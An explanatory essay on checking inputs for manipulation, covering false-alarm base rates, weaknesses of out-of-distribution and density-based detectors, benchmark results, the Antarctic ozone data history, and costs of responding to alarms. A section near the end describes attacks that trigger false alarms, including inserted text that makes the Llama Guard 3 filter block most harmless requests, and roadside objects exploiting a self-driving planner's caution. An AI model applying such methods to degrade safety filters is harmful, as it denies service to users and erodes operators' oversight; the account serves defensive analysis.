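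Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would still leave a third of the alarms false. He then compared published results with the rate he required. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high, but some that looked for known attacks came close.

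Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate one false alarm for every real one, and thought even this was generous. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already have stopped trusting the alarm at that rate. He also mentioned old advice for burglars to tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

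The result depends heavily on the base rate, which Axelsson had to guess. If 10% of inputs were manipulated, 91% of the alarms from the same check would be real. A check that is nearly useless when applied to all traffic can therefore be useful on a small subset that is already suspect, such as claims from accounts opened in the past hour.

A second check can have the same effect. If it has the same error rates and examines only the flagged inputs, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms will be real. This calculation assumes the two checks make mistakes independently, but two detectors that measure how unusual an X-ray looks will probably both flag a patient with unusual anatomy.

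### What strangeness says about manipulation

Out-of-distribution detectors score how unlike the training data an input is. A defender who uses one to find manipulation needs a different quantity, the odds that someone manipulated an input $x$:

$$\frac{P(\text{manipulated}\mid x)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x)}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{manipulated})}{p(x\mid\text{honest})}$$

At best, the detector estimates how common $x$ is among honest inputs, which is the denominator of the last fraction. The numerator is how often attackers would produce $x$, and clean data contains no information about that.

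Suppose one genuine chest X-ray in 10,000 shows the heart on the right side. Forgers copy ordinary images, so only one forged X-ray in a million shows this. The feature is then a hundred times rarer among forged X-rays than among genuine ones. Seeing it should make forgery seem less likely, but a detector that flags unusual images would treat it as a sign of forgery.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about detecting data from a different source. Many detectors reuse a trained classifier. Some measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the classification is. Neither measurement directly tests whether the input comes from a different source. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may label an airplane a dog with high confidence,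 because it did not need to learn features that distinguish airplanes from either animal.

Researchers trained a small network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector based on the network's features could recognize pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The detector scored 53.7% on AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. The detector did poorly because the network had learned nothing that distinguishes dogs from cats.

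Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is foreign, because classifiers can be unsure about ordinary inputs and confident about foreign ones. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were less certain about ordinary ImageNet photographs that showed several objects, since more than one label could be right. Detectors based on uncertainty separated these photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers were also no less certain about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, than about familiar pictures.

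### Models that estimate how likely an image is

A more direct approach is to train a density model, which learns how likely each possible image is, and to reject unlikely images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389 bits. The model therefore assigned them a far higher likelihood than images of the kind it was trained on.

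Two other types of density model also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the animals and vehicles they were trained on. A model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always received the highest likelihoods, and that correcting the score for image complexity made such models competitive with the best detectors of the time.

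An outcome can be more likely than any other and still be strange. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But so many sequences have about 60 heads that we practically always get one of those, and 100 heads in a row would make people suspect a trick. Similarly, a very plain picture can have a high likelihood although hardly any real photograph looks like it.

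Better density models don't necessarily solve the problem. When Li and colleagues deliberately made one model fit its own data worse, it became better at detecting foreign images. They also found that a modern image generator could fail badly as a detector.

### Results on current benchmarks

Detectors work well on pictures that differ greatly from the training data and much worse on similar ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists an AUROC of 96% for ReAct, one of the better standard methods, on nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection, and 73% on SSB-hard, a set of pictures that resemble the familiar classes.

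Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 pictures in its validation set that belonged to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detectors on each of eight trained classifiers. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary pictures, the best combination of detector and classifier still missed 64.4% of the foreign ones. Models that compare pictures with text did somewhat better when given a suitable list of foreign labels, but every method they tried missed at least 51%.

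Some published results also overstate how well a detector will handle new kinds of data. Developers often adjust a detector with examples from one foreign dataset, then test it on other pictures from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared this with a test on a foreign dataset new to the detector. The table shows the AUROC of a simple detector that uses the classifier's features.

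| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score that uses no foreign examples | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Adjusted and tested on the same foreign dataset | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Adjusted on other foreign datasets | 91.7% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the adjusted detector performed worse on unseen datasets than a score that used no foreign examples. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation dataset, which is common practice, did not cause this problem.

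These tests use pictures that are unlike the model's training data but that nobody designed to get past the check. Most are also everyday photographs, so a hospital needs tests on medical images, for which *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) offers benchmarks.

### The Antarctic ozone readings

In October 1983, NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite measured extremely low ozone levels over Antarctica. According to the popular story, NASA's software discarded these readings as errors, and nobody at the agency noticed until British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985. Bhartia and McPeters, two of the NASA scientists involved, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018).

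The software calculated ozone levels with the help of 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered 200 to 650 Dobson units. (A hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick.) It could not process readings far outside this range reliably, so it flagged them. The lower limit was 180 units, according to Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*

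NASA was about nine months behind and did not process the October data until June 1984. (Schmidt dates this to August.) The team noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life, but soon ruled that out.

The NASA team next looked for a measurement from the ground. The American station at the South Pole, which they trusted, had wrongly reported normal values, about twice as high as the satellite's. As Gavin Schmidt explains, someone had read the wrong channels on the station's instrument, and its scientists withdrew the figures in 1986. The team confirmed the satellite's readings with the station's data for October 1984, and that December it submitted a summary for a conference the following August.

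Better evidence had existed all along at Halley Bay, the British station in Antarctica. In October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin, a member of the British team, wrote to a NASA centre asking whether satellites could confirm his low readings. That centre didn't run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone passed his question on to the people who did.

Joseph Farman, the lead author of the British paper, gave a more critical account of NASA's part. In an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he says that the software flagged about 70% of the October data but nobody was looking at the flags. The December 1984 summary supports the NASA scientists on the main point, since they wrote it months before Farman's paper appeared. Both sides agree that NASA kept the data.

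The limit on plausible ozone readings was based on past atmospheric conditions, so a flagged reading could mean that either the instrument or the atmosphere had changed. Because NASA had kept the flagged readings, the team could add profiles for lower ozone levels and reprocess the data. A single impossible reading suggests a fault, but a sharp rise in flags over one region, with normal values elsewhere, is harder to explain as a fault.

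The case also shows a risk of checking data against an independent measurement, which may itself be wrong. The South Pole station's error delayed the correct conclusion by months, even though the station was independent of the satellite and no attacker was involved.

### What to do after an alarm

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to an alarm. The table compares four responses for a program that searches X-rays for urgent cases and for a self-driving car.

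| Response | Cost in the hospital | Cost in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | The patient gets no automatic result | The car drives on without that picture |
| Use a simpler rule | Doctors read the X-rays in order of arrival, so an urgent case may wait | The car slows down or stops, and another car may hit it from behind |
| Measure again | The patient waits longer and receives more radiation | The next picture arrives in a fraction of a second |
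| Ask a person | A radiologist spends several minutes | The driver has to understand the situation at once |

A second measurement takes the car little effort and removes brief faults, such as a reflection in one frame. It does not help against a pattern that someone has fixed to the car in front, because the pattern will also be in the next frame. In the hospital, a new X-ray corrects a badly exposed picture, but a patient with unusual anatomy will look just as unusual the second time. Doctors would need another kind of evidence, such as an earlier scan or a physical examination.

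Human review works well in the hospital because a radiologist usually has a few minutes to check an input. A car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up and take control. The car therefore has to respond safely on its own before a person can take over.

The value of a check depends on the response to its alarms, as a rough calculation shows. In the example with a million inputs, an alarm has a 0.94% chance of being real. If a missed manipulation costs €1,000, ignoring an alarm costs €9.41 on average. A €2 review is therefore worthwhile if the reviewer can recognise the manipulation, even though more than 99% of reviews find nothing. Automatic rejection isn't worthwhile if turning away an honest customer costs €50, because it would cost about €49.50 per alarm to prevent an average of €9.41 in damage.

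This makes a 1% false alarm rate look more acceptable than it does in Axelsson's argument. But the 10,094 reviews would take about 336 hours at two minutes each, and the calculation holds only if the reviewer is as careful with the last alarm as with the first. Even an attentive reviewer can't recognise a false invoice by reading it and has to call the supplier, which costs more than €2.

### Alarms that an attacker causes on purpose

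If an alarm stops a service, an attacker can try to stop the service by triggering alarms. This may be easier than getting a manipulated input past the check, because the attacker doesn't also have to fool the protected model.

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested Llama Guard 3, a language model that developers use to block unsafe requests to another model. When they inserted about 30 characters of seemingly harmless text into users' requests, Llama Guard 3 blocked more than 97% of requests it should have accepted, including ordinary questions about mathematics and programming.

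The attacker in this test knows the filter's parameters, which is realistic for a model that anyone can download. The attacker must also be able to change the template that the victim's software adds to every request, for example through a security flaw or by offering a malicious template for download. Someone with that much access could crash the software instead, but Zhang and colleagues point out that blocked requests are less noticeable than a crash. They ran the test on collections of sample requests, not on a live service.

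An attacker may not need access to a computer. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes how an attacker can use harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes left beside the road, to exploit the excessive caution of a self-driving car's planning software. A search program found nine such flaws in three open-source planners. The sensors report the boxes correctly, so this attack uses no false data. The same caution would also make a car vulnerable to someone who can trigger its plausibility checks.

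An attacker can also provoke false alarms to help get manipulated inputs through. After thousands of them, the operator may raise the threshold or switch off the check to keep the service running. If the operator blocks senders after several alarms, an attacker who can slip text into a customer's documents might get that customer blocked. Operators should test how many false alarms an attacker can cause, as well as how many occur by accident. They can also limit the damage by refusing only the flagged inputs instead of stopping the whole service.

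### Whose honest inputs fail the check

False alarms affect some groups more than others. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold so that 5% of all unmanipulated X-rays fail the check. If 1% of patients have a rare condition and 60% of their X-rays fail, the rate for everyone else is about 4.4%. The hospital cannot tell from the overall 5% rate that the check rejects most X-rays from patients with the condition. In the ozone case, the flags were similarly concentrated in the one region where the atmosphere had changed.

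Some of the clearest measurements come from text filters. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained to detect offensive language were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as other tweets. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers, but hardly any by American schoolchildren. Both kinds of filter judge honest writers by their choice of words, as a prompt filter does, though neither looks for manipulated inputs.

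The essays failed because their wording was too predictable, whereas a perplexity filter flags text that is too unpredictable, so honest writers can fail for either reason.

There is less evidence about rare patients. Li and colleagues give pictures from other hospitals and speech with other accents as examples of honest data that differs from the training data, but they don't measure how often detectors reject each group. They argue that a model should often handle such data correctly instead of flagging it. Improving detection can make this harder. When they trained an image classifier to be unsure about pictures unlike its training data, it became better at detecting most kinds of them, but its accuracy on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions fell by more than 10%.

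An operator can measure the false alarm rate separately for each group she can identify, though there may be too few examples of a rare condition for a reliable figure. She can then collect more training data from the groups with the highest rates, or give them a looser threshold. An attacker can exploit a looser threshold if senders can choose their own group. If he learns that the check is more lenient with X-rays from a small clinic, he can label his forgery as coming from there, unless the clinic has to sign its images.
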